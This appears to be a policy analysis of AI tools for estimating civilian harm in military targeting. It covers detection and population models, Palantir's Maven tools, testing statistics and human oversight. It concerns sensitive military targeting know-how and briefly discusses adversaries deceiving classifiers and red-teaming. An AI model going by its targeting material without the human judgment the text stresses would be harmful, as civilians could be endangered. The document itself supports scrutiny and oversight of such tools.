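The law of war's rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to apply the estimation method when they evaluate proportionality, but the estimate cannot replace the commander's judgment.

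One reason is that the estimate contains no information about military advantage. Two expected civilian casualties might be excessive if the target is an empty truck, and 50 might not be if it is a missile battery about to fire on a city. The law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A commander has to compare them in good faith, as a reasonable commander would with the same information.

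The estimate also omits some of the harm the commander must weigh. The worksheet counts people killed or injured, but the rule also covers damage to homes and other civilian objects. If a strike would destroy a water plant, the commander may have to consider foreseeable illness in the following weeks, which the density tables do not account for.

Commanders have a separate duty to take feasible precautions. If they can feasibly wait and achieve the same result at night, when the school is empty, they should do so even if 50 casualties would not be excessive. The five levels partly reflect this duty, because analysts try less harmful weapons and tactics before they estimate casualties.

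The casualty cutoff was a policy tool for deciding who had to approve a strike. Whether an estimate is above or below the cutoff does not determine whether the strike is lawful. An AI tool that displayed "proportionate" next to an estimate would be presenting the result of a judgment that no one had made.

### What AI can supply

**Detecting people and vehicles.** A detection model draws boxes around the people and vehicles it finds in drone video or satellite images, often with a count and a confidence score. These counts could help estimate the number of passers-by, whom the standard method mostly leaves out. But a model can miss people under trees, in shadow or in a tight group, and it cannot detect people under a roof from ordinary camera images. It can also count the same person twice if they leave the frame and return.

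**Classifying buildings.** Here the inputs are images, maps and sometimes records of activity, and the output is a likely use, such as "warehouse, 90 percent". The main weakness is that a building's use can change without altering its appearance from above. Passing on only the most likely label also discards important information. In the worked example, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the building is a warehouse and a 10 percent chance that it is a school. The expected number of casualties is then

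0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.125.

That is nearly five times the figure for a warehouse, although "warehouse" is by far the more likely label. The worksheet has room for only one building type, so an analyst who enters the most likely label leaves most of the expected harm out of the estimate. The density table in the 2009 instruction also has no row for a building of unknown use. Analysts treat such a building as protected but still have to choose the closest listed type to estimate how many people are inside.

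A population model can combine census figures, building sizes and phone locations to estimate how many people are in each building at a given hour. This could be more accurate than a table that gives every apartment building in a region the same density. However, data quickly becomes outdated in war because people flee some districts and crowd into others. Phone data can also miss people without phones, including young children, and a network failure may make a whole neighborhood look empty.

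**Tracking daily patterns.** Software can learn from repeated observations when people usually arrive at and leave a place, a routine analysts call a "pattern of life". It can then suggest when a strike would endanger the fewest people. The prediction can fail on a holiday or the day of a funeral. It can also miss people who stay indoors, such as bedridden people or families hiding from the fighting, because they produce no movement to track.

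Some software that searches for signs of civilians is fairly simple. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which searches databases for schools, hospitals, homes and other places within a set distance of a target. The search always includes the global no-strike list, and the customer chooses the other databases, the distance and how many times staff must run the check.

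Target Workbench, a separate Palantir application, can use AI to scan less structured material, such as news reports, aid workers' documents, photographs and social media posts. Palantir's engineers told the magazine that it could find civilians temporarily in an area whom users might otherwise miss. This seems to be one of the more promising uses of AI, because no-strike data can be out of date and staff rarely have time to read everything written about an area. But the search can fail if a post is old, a place name has several spellings or residents have no internet access. An enemy could also plant false reports.

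In Target Workbench, users confirm or reject each AI detection before adding it to the check. This helps them remove false alarms, but if the AI misses a family, they have no detection to review. To catch such errors, someone has to look for civilians independently of the AI.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that he embraces such tools but would not use them in a war with China. He expects thousands of targets a day and argues the most important ones would be in deep bunkers, away from civilians. A Pentagon official replied that fast operations put civilians at much higher risk and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. Deptula's argument is sound for an isolated bunker, which might pass at Level 1 anyway, but weaker for ports, bridges and power stations near cities, where a long target list would leave staff less time to search for civilians by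 hand.

**Summarizing with language models.** A large language model can summarize reports and detections or answer questions about them. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, warns that these models can produce confident but incorrect outputs. Omissions may be harder to notice. If one of 40 reports mentions families sheltering in a factory, a fluent summary may leave that out. It may also drop dates and expressions of doubt, so that "possibly empty in March" becomes "empty". Links to the original reports help a reader check what the summary includes, but to find what is missing, the reader has to open the other reports too.

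An error in one of these functions can also carry over into the others. If a classifier labels the school a warehouse, a population model may assign it five occupants, and a language model may then generate a report of low risk to civilians. An analyst may see three outputs that agree, although all of them depend on the same mistake.

### "No civilians detected" and "no civilians present"

Civilians may be present even when a search detects none. How strongly a result of "no civilians detected" supports the conclusion that none are present depends on how likely the search was to find any who were there.

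Let *h* be the probability, before the search, that civilians are present, and let *d* be the probability that the search would detect them if they were. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that civilians are present after a search has found none is

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50 percent chance that civilians are at a site, and the model then detects no one. If any civilians there would be in an open courtyard, where the model detects people 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If they would be under trees, where it detects people 60 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 29 percent. If they would be under a solid roof that the camera cannot see through, the chance stays at 50 percent. The screen could show the same message in all three cases.

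Searching again helps only if the new search could detect what the last one missed. Ten more passes with the same camera won't reveal whether people are under a roof, but a thermal view of the doorway at dawn or a phone call to a local aid group might. A display could mark areas that the sensors could not search, so that operators are less likely to mistake them for empty ones.

Database searches raise the same problem. An empty result from a Collateral Concern Check means only that the chosen databases list no matching place within the chosen distance, so civilians may still be present. This matters especially at Level 1, where an analyst who takes an empty result as proof that there are no civilians may end the analysis.

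### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System combines many of these functions on one map. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over much of the work. The wider Maven program also includes the computer-vision models that produce the detections the Smart System displays.

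According to CSIS, the command responsible for the Middle East connected the system to 179 data sources in 2024. The system helps staff manage targets, plan operations and share intelligence with allies. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it had about 80,000 a year later.

Maven also includes tools based on language models, which let users ask questions about documents they upload, work with AI assistants, and build and release their own functions without writing code. A unit might therefore be able to build its own tool for summarizing civilian risks without a formal program to develop a casualty estimator. The underlying model can also change. Anthropic's Claude had powered these tools, but in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from products used in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the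 decision in court.

NATO's own version of the Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). That status does not show that staff use it well to understand civilian life. The same month, *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability* (CCOE, 2026), from a center for cooperation between armed forces and civilians, found that people widely described Maven as "underused and poorly understood". It added that no analytical system can reliably support commanders without validated, structured inputs.

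### The civilian environment layer

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence tried to improve those inputs. Its staff had noticed that military exercises seldom portrayed civilians realistically. They developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven to show information about civilian life on the map that commanders and their staffs already used.

The Department of War says the layer can support targeting, intelligence, planning and civil affairs, the military specialty that deals with local populations and authorities. The center built on earlier experiments by Army civil affairs units and refined the layer with Army special operations forces and companies. It then adapted one version for work with NATO partners and another for the headquarters of the major American commands.

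A targeting officer is more likely to notice a clinic on the main map than in a separate report. But an empty part of the map may mean only that nobody has entered data for it. The department's report does not specify what data the map layer contains, how often anyone updates it, or whether it has changed a decision about a real strike.

### The 97 percent figure

The center also developed a prototype AI assistant by adding its own knowledge of civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform used across the Army. It then worked with a company to test a version connected to Maven in an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon. In the same report, the department says this pilot let civil affairs staff validate information about the civilian environment in 97 percent less time.

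A reduction of that size would cut 100 minutes of work to three. The report does not give the actual times, the number of cases, a definition of "validating", or how often the staff reached the right answer with and without the assistant. The figure therefore measures speed on one task in one exercise, and does not show that the assistant made casualty estimates more accurate or that it would reduce civilian harm.

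Shoker and Dorsey also worry that tools meant to protect civilians are being judged by speed, which is already prioritized in the rest of targeting. The concern is reasonable, especially since the department presents the saved time as freeing staff for "other tasks". But speed can also help civilians, because a casualty estimate soon goes out of date and a report about displaced families is of no use if staff finish checking it after the strike.

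The effect on accuracy depends on which part of the work became faster. If the assistant mainly shortened data gathering, staff could have checked the information as carefully as before, but if it shortened the checking, they may have accepted errors they would previously have caught. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that before such technology, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. He was describing intelligence work in general, and the matching number appears to be a coincidence.

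An exercise could help settle this, because its organizers can decide in advance where the simulated civilians are. One team could work with the assistant and another without it, and the organizers could then compare how many civilians each team missed and how long each took.

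## What rigorous testing and assurance would have to show

An exercise with simulated civilians is one way to gather the kind of evidence the noncombatant clause required before an agency let AI determine a casualty estimate. How much evidence is enough depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how closely the test resembles the war.

### From test results to assurance

Testing means running a system under known conditions and recording what it does, and evaluation means judging the results against what users need. For example, testers might run a people-counting model on 500 clips of drone video and find that it misses 4 percent of the people in them. Evaluating that result means deciding whether the miss rate is low enough for estimating casualties.

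Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose in real use. If the specification requires a count of people visible in daylight, a model that counts them correctly passes verification. It can still fail validation, because staff need to know how many people a strike would endanger, including those indoors.

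All of this work supports assurance, which is also one of NSPM-11's pillars. A National Academies report quotes a description of testing and its related checks as the activity that produces the evidence for an assurance argument. For the counting model, the claim might be that it misses no more than one person in 100 in daylight video of open country. The test results would support this claim only if the test clips resemble the video forces will collect, the clips were labeled correctly, and the version in the field is the one the testers ran.

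### Well-defined uses and entire lifecycles

"Maven" is too broad to be a well-defined use. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon was extending the system to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting data. A usable definition would name the task, the sensor, the terrain, the users and the decision the output informs, as in "counting people outdoors in daylight drone video of farmland, for analysts who check every detection".

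Callahan (2025) similarly argues in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* that a tool for targeting at sea needs different test scenarios from one for planning in dense cities. His argument holds even though he works for Scale AI, which develops such tests and so has a commercial interest in them.

In an unofficial dialogue, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe endorsed testing over "entire lifecycles." CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes their 22 recommended practices, which include continual testing and a rigorous search for hazards before forces move a system to a new operational context. The participants could not bind their governments, but their agreement suggests that the technical case for repeated testing does not depend on any one country's view of the law.

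### Error rates and base rates

Even a precise error rate can mislead users who don't know the base rate, which here is the share of fighters among the people the software examines. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. The table shows the results of running it on 10,000 people in two places.

| | Few fighters | Many fighters |
|---|---|---|
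| Fighters present | 100 | 5,000 |
| Civilians present | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Civilians flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Civilians as a share of everyone flagged | 85% | 5% |

The classifier is equally good in both places. Where fighters are rare, however, 5 percent of a very large number of civilians outnumbers 90 percent of a small number of fighters. If *b* is the share of fighters, *s* the share of fighters the classifier catches and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the civilian share of the people it flags is

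*f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*).

Overall accuracy does not show what share of the people flagged are civilians. Where fighters are few, the classifier labels 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, which makes it about 95 percent accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate. A test on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would also mislead, because only 5 percent of the people flagged in the test would be civilians. If the same classifier were then used in a town with few fighters, that share could be 85 percent.

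To bring the civilian share down to 10 percent where fighters are few, the classifier could flag only about ten of the 9,900 civilians, or 0.1 percent. Requiring a second classifier to agree would help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two would agree on 81 fighters and about 25 civilians, so the civilian share would fall to 23 percent. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because two models that examine the same video will tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a farmer because he carries a rifle.

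How much this matters depends on how staff use the software. If they use it only to leave fighters out of a count of bystanders, it wrongly leaves out 5 percent of the civilians in either place. If they use it to choose whom to attack, 85 percent of the people it identifies as targets in the first of the two places are civilians, and the harm estimate for the strike would also omit them.

Military planners already make a rough version of this calculation. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, said some people expect to accept weaker algorithms in a western Pacific war than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave the area. This reasoning holds only if the ships have left. If a fishing fleet without radios were still there, the base rate of civilian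 ships would be higher than assumed, and the software's error rate on the test range would not reflect that.

### How many trials a claim needs

Demonstrating a low error rate takes many trials. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough error-free trials to bring that probability down to 5 percent, which takes roughly 3/*p* trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 error-free trials, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If one error occurs during the test, the 1 percent claim requires about 470 trials in total.

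A system with an error rate of 1 percent has about a one-in-20 chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a buyer tests 20 such systems and keeps the one that made no errors, its clean record may be due to luck.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of a courtyard are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because the light, the camera angle and the people hardly change. The trials have to include the cases the claim covers, too. If a model finds nobody in 3,000 scenes of empty desert, that shows it raises few false alarms there, but not how often it misses people who are present.

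Each condition that matters needs its own trials. Day and night, summer and winter, and farmland, forest and city make 12 combinations, so supporting a claim of a 1 percent error rate in every combination would take about 3,600 error-free trials. Testers can reduce this number by assuming that results carry over between similar conditions, but that assumption becomes part of the assurance argument and also needs evidence.

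An error rate of 1 percent may also be too high for a large campaign. According to Shoker and Dorsey, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days. If a tool had produced one estimate for each target and got 1 percent wrong, about 130 would have been wrong.

### What changes between the test and the field

Maven's early record shows how far accuracy can fall in unfamiliar surroundings. Just Security reports that in early testing its software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that the software's accuracy dropped to 30 percent in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Maven's first use,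 in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to another review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

These figures come from the project's first years, and computer vision has improved a great deal since. But the Pentagon does not seem to have published an accuracy figure for the models it uses now, and Manson argued in March 2026 that the public cannot judge whether the military is moving too fast without concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable. The old figures also mostly concern finding military equipment, and a tool could become excellent at that without getting any better at noticing civilians.

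Even with better models, a test still samples only past conditions. In Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were unprepared for snow and for Russian tanks with their turrets blown off. Other changes can be harder to see, such as when a new camera or a compressed video feed alters the images a model receives while the scene stays the same. People also change their behavior. If displaced families start sleeping in vehicles, a model trained to recognize occupied houses may overlook them.

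An enemy may also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Callahan gives the example of a commercial vehicle made to look like a military truck, and recommends "red teams" that try to fool a system before it reaches the field. Deception can make a harm estimate too high, as when fighters pass as civilians, which may protect them from attack. It could also make the estimate too low if someone makes an aid convoy look military, which they might do to provoke an attack that the world would condemn.

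After a model is updated, the version in use may no longer be the version anyone tested. Manson describes American staff in 2022 gathering new satellite images and having companies retrain the algorithms overnight. That was probably a sensible response to models that could not find tanks in snow, but testers could have spent at most a few hours with each new version. Retraining a model to find more tanks can also change how it handles tractors and buses.

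A partial remedy is to keep a set of labeled scenes and retest the model on them after every update. The developers must not train on those scenes, or the model may do well on them without doing well elsewhere. Someone also has to add new scenes as the war changes. Even a small set, if it included buses, would reveal that an overnight update had made the model start confusing them with armored vehicles.

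### Missing ground truth

To score a model, testers must compare its output with the facts, or ground truth, which they often lack after a real strike. The dead may be under rubble in territory the attacker does not control, and a recovered body does not by itself show whether the person was a fighter. Staff may have little evidence except the video used for the original estimate, and their assessment can then repeat any mistake in that estimate.

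Such mistakes can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose software wrongly flags a man as a fighter, forces kill him, and an analyst records him as a fighter because of the flag. The flag now appears correct in the record. If developers train the next version on that record, they teach the model to repeat the error.

The available cases are also a biased sample. Forces investigate some of the places they strike, but they rarely go back to a house they spared because the software reported a crowd inside, so false alarms remain unknown. Strikes whose victims nobody reports are also missing from the sample. Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, and describe a gap between such counts and the harm the Pentagon acknowledges. Whichever count is closer to the truth, a developer who used only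 the official one could be testing the model against incomplete records.

The physical side of the estimate is easier to test than the part that depends on a neighborhood's daily life, because engineers can reproduce a building more easily than the routines of the people around it. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, a joint program detonated munitions under a two-story structure to learn how blast and debris affect people and nearby buildings, then used the data to improve its estimation tools.

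Testers can obtain ground truth before a war. They could fly a drone over a town in a friendly country, have the software estimate how many people are in each building, and compare the results with a survey on the ground. This would reveal a tool that cannot estimate occupancy in peacetime, which is presumably easier than doing so in wartime, but it would not reproduce how people move under bombardment.

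### Protected emblems

Some protected people and places carry signs that a camera can record. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical personnel and facilities, and relief organizations use their own logos. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, found that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize humanitarian workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It adds that the emblems "appear to be absent" from the training data, or that the models treat them as background. This last claim is an inference, since the military does not publish its training sets.

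The article proposes pass/fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes that commanders certify, before deployment, that someone has validated the system for local humanitarian organizations and civilian conditions. Both ideas are practical. In the emblem tests, testers know the correct answer in advance, can paint the emblem on vehicles and roofs, and can vary the dust, angle and light. They would need hundreds of such scenes, for the reasons given above, but could stage them in peacetime.

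A test limited to the three legal emblems would miss much of the difficulty of identifying noncombatants. The World Central Kitchen vehicles that Israel struck in Gaza in April 2024 visibly displayed the charity's logo, which is not one of those emblems. Aid operations can also resemble military ones, because relief workers travel in groups, use armored vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange safe passage.

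Fighters might misuse an emblem if they knew that it always stopped an attack. That risk is a reason for the software to send the case to a person instead of settling it automatically, but it doesn't justify leaving emblem recognition untested. The more serious danger may be that operators treat the lack of an emblem as a sign that a building is a lawful target, when most homes and nearly all civilians carry no emblem.

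### Language models in targeting work

Tests are even scarcer for the large language models now entering targeting work. Just Security's article on the Senate bills quotes a sworn declaration from June 2026 in which the Pentagon's AI chief stated that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven. Those workflows helped forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in the Iran war. The quoted text does not establish whether Grok had any part in estimating civilian harm.

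Shoker, who once led the geopolitics team at OpenAI, and Dorsey argue that no one has shown such models to be fit for this work. AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and the tests that determine whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the law of war or support for military decisions. Most of these tests are also run in calm, controlled settings. Shoker and Dorsey want testers to examine the whole system, including the data, screen, operators, chain of command and pace of work. This is the right approach for casualty estimates because an analyst who would check a summary against its sources when rested may put it straight into an estimate when she has 20 seconds.

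Callahan describes one attempt at a specialized test, in which Scale AI and CSIS gave language models foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. The models recommended escalation more readily for the United States and Britain than for China, Russia or India. The result shows that a general-purpose model can have a bias that only a test in the relevant field reveals, though this test did not cover targeting.

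He also proposes testing models on proportionality, for example by checking whether they suggest a smaller weapon when a school is near the target. Such suggestions are fairly easy to score, but judgments about whether harm is excessive are much harder. Experienced lawyers may disagree about the correct answer, and the score would then measure agreement with whoever wrote the test.

Testing for omissions is a better place to start. Testers could hide one report of families sheltering in a factory among 39 others, ask the model for a summary of risks to civilians, and record whether the summary mentions the families. They could then vary the wording, the report's position and the number of documents. Three hundred varied trials without an omission would support a claim that the model omits such a report less than 1 percent of the time under those conditions. A second round, with analysts using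 the model, could measure how often they notice that a summary has left out the families.

### Pentagon guidance and test offices

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter the output, the models are hard to interpret, and developers change them so often that testers cannot easily generalize from one set of results.

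The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start, so that they can help write testable requirements and decide how forces should use the system. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish that a system will or will not behave in a certain way. Proof can be powerful where engineers can state the property exactly, such as "the software never deletes a no-strike entry". No one has an exact mathematical definition of a civilian in a video image, so checking whether a system identifies civilians correctly still depends on trials. The first edition leaves issues specific to generative AI, including language models, to later editions.

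Developmental testing mainly helps engineers improve a system, while operational testing examines whether ordinary users can carry out realistic missions with it. In 1983, Congress created an independent office for operational testing, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, gives figures that add up to 89 authorized civilian positions that May, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a GAO figure of 126 positions before the cut, so the starting number is uncertain, but both sources give 30 after the cut. According to GAO, the officers who assess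 individual weapons each had to take on more programs.

The list of programs that DOT&E oversees also shrank from 265 to 173 in a year, though the office merged some entries, so the real loss is somewhat smaller. The September 2025 list does not name Maven, but a public list might omit classified programs. It does include the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, an Army system that processes intelligence for targeting, so the office can oversee software that supports targeting.

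DOT&E's results show why independent testers are useful. It judged the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 system evaluations it reviewed for fiscal year 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The proportions were similar over the previous nine years, so the staff cuts do not explain them. Testing fell short for reasons that included too little data for rigorous analysis and test versions that differed from what forces received. When approving test plans, the office often noted that they did not cover some environments enough, including the arctic and the tropics. Maven's models had trouble in similar environments, including snow and jungle.

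GAO's review covered only this office, but the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the armed services and other parts of the Pentagon also test AI. Their work may be good, but outsiders have little basis for judging it unless someone independent reports the results. DOT&E acknowledges that it needs more expertise in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI systems.

### No worse than trained humans

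Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, one of several in 2026 that would require testing, would hold AI to the error rate of trained human operators. This standard does not demand perfection from software, since people make mistakes too. Manson describes five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot. The early tank figures show that a machine can do worse than a human, although one member of the Maven team, recalling a case in which American forces fired on their own side, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Modern War Institute (2026), a research center at West Point, takes the more careful view that algorithms can process more than people can but are not necessarily more accurate.

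To apply the standard, testers first have to decide which errors to count. A model could make fewer mistakes than analysts overall because it rarely mistakes a rock for a person, and still miss more children. For casualty estimates, testers therefore need to compare the rate of missed civilians separately. They also need to test analysts under the conditions they would have without the software. Outperforming exhausted analysts who have ten seconds per image would prove little if the real alternative was a rested team with ten minutes.

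Small differences also take many test cases to detect. If analysts miss 1 percent of civilians and a model misses 2 percent, the model misses twice as many. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need about 2,300 independent cases each for the analysts and the model. A smaller test could easily show no significant difference, and the model would pass. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to show that the model is not worse by more than a stated margin, so that having too few cases would count against the model.

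Software with the same error rate as human analysts can still cause more harm if it increases the number of attacks. Just Security reports that target selection on the first day of the Iran war was ten times as fast as American forces could manage before Maven. Ten times as many estimates with the same error rate would contain ten times as many errors. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect every command on the same day, whereas human errors vary from one analyst to another.

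Because the noncombatant clause required people to oversee the estimate, the test that best fits it compares analysts working with the tool to analysts working without it. Analysts and the tool together can do better than either alone. Kraus recounts a raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. They can also do worse than analysts alone, if automation bias leads the analysts to abandon their own correct judgments. The human standard is a reasonable minimum if testers apply it to analysts and the tool together, test them in the conditions where they will work, and count missed civilians separately.

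### The cost of delay

The main objection to strict testing is that it keeps useful tools away from people who need them. If a model would have found a family that analysts missed, every month of testing before its release may lead to more deaths. A Maven team member made a version of this argument about the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians. Kraus reports that the team member wrote that the victims would have survived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed. According to Kraus, Maven played no part in that strike.

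The argument has some force in general, but the Kabul strike is weak evidence for it. The team member blamed Google's resistance to the project, not testing. It is also unclear whether the models of 2021 would have prevented the strike. They would have had to detect the children or correct the analysts' belief that water containers held explosives, and only a test on similar scenes could show whether they could. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raises the possibility that models trained on old car-bomb cases might instead flag innocent people loading containers into a car.

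Early release does not guarantee early benefits. Maven met its deadline to field algorithms by the end of 2017, but the special operations troops in Somalia who received them found the software useless and disconnected it. It became helpful only after a contractor had worked with the troops. Releasing a tool without adequate testing can also leave its users to deal with its flaws. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's concern that, after the cuts at DOT&E, troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". An analyst can work around a weakness such as poor detection under trees only if someone has recorded it.

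Much of the delay is avoidable. In a separate review, GAO recommended involving testers when officials plan a purchase, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' comments throughout. For a detection model, the slow part is gathering and labeling scenes. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. Preparing another 3,000 for testing would add about 30 percent to that work. Once the test set exists, a computer can quickly test each new version of the model on it, even during a war.

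Some delay would remain, and how much is justified depends on what the tool is allowed to do. A tool that can only add people to an estimate needs less evidence than one that can remove them, because a false alarm usually wastes time, while people the tool misses may be killed. Forces could release a detector early, use it only to raise the count, and keep their existing checks. They could let it clear a site only after it had passed the larger tests. Hurried staff might still start to treat a lack of detections as clearance, so early users would have to keep searching for civilians as if they did not have the detector.

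## What trained human oversight has to consist of

Even a tool that has passed demanding tests will sometimes report an occupied house as empty. The noncombatant clause relied on trained people to catch such errors but did not state what they had to be able to do. The standard terms for human oversight are not much more specific.

### The loop, judgment, control and care

The oldest terms describe a person's role in an automated process. A person is "in the loop" if the system waits for a human command before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can override it. Humans are "out of the loop" if no person takes part.

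DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should drop terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop." One of his objections is that which term applies depends on which process one means. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. In the same way, an analyst who signs a harm estimate is in the loop for the strike, even if software counted the people and labeled the building before she looked at anything. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum quality for the human's part, so someone who clicks "approve" without reading is still in the loop.

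Directive 3000.09 has set the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. The standard concerns the quality of a person's part in a decision, but it applies to weapons, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the situation. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) considered ethical principles of this kind too subjective to act on. They compiled 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, which officials could rewrite as testable contract requirements.

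The term "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States has not formally adopted it, although DiNapoli argues that American practice already amounts to a disjointed form of it. Just Security found no comprehensive definition of the term in the Senate's 2026 bills on military AI.

Oversight of a casualty estimate requires both the judgment to recognize an error and the control to act on it. An operator with a working stop button cannot use it well unless he has some way of knowing that something is wrong, and an analyst may see that a count is too low but have no way to change it.

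"Judgment and care", the phrase in the noncombatant clause, comes from the Pentagon's AI principles. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed *AI Principles* that said people "should exercise appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible" for AI systems. When the Pentagon adopted its version in February 2020, it wrote "judgment and care". It did not define "care", but in ordinary use the word concerns how someone works. An analyst who glances at a screen and guesses correctly has arguably used judgment without taking care.

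The 2024 Framework calls for judgment and care in the human oversight of casualty estimates, while the same list calls for a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. Merely clicking to approve an estimate does not meet the standard of judgment and care.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

Suppose software reports that a farm building is empty, and an analyst has to decide whether to enter zero civilians for it in the harm estimate. To do more than pass the number along, she has to see the evidence behind it, know how the software tends to fail, have enough time to review it, form her own view, and be able to reject the software's finding.

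If the screen shows only "0 persons, 94 percent", a reviewer can judge whether zero is plausible for a farm building, but she can't check it. She needs the video itself, the time it was recorded, and a map of what the camera could not see. If the software drew on written reports, she also needs those, including the ones it left out of its summary.

Some designers try to meet this need with "explainable AI", which displays reasons for an output. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which such features led people to evaluate military recommendations more thoughtfully. But a 2025 review of research on automation bias found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely. Someone also has to check the explanation itself, and a fluent one may make the analyst less inclined to open the video. For a casualty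 estimate, the original images and reports should come before any explanation.

A reviewer who knows how the software fails knows where to look. An overall miss rate of 4 percent is little help with a particular barn, but if she knows that most of the people missed in testing were under trees, she can examine the orchard beside it.

The reviewer also has to look beyond the cases the software selects. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems shape the choices before a person sees them. If a program sorts 200 buildings and sends the reviewer only the 15 where it detected people, she can review those 15 flawlessly and still miss a family in one of the other 185.

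### How people respond to wrong advice

An independent view may be the hardest of these to secure. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and then 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot gave a randomly generated opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

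When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online, even though it had told them it could make mistakes. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 percent to 54 percent in the laboratory, and from 65 percent to 41 percent online, which is worse than chance. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information.

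Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real target identification, and the participants were not soldiers. Participants could study the image again for as long as they liked, but without its symbol, so they could not recheck their answer. Someone who is unsure and cannot recheck has some reason to accept a second opinion, so the result applies most directly to reviewers who see an output without the evidence behind it.

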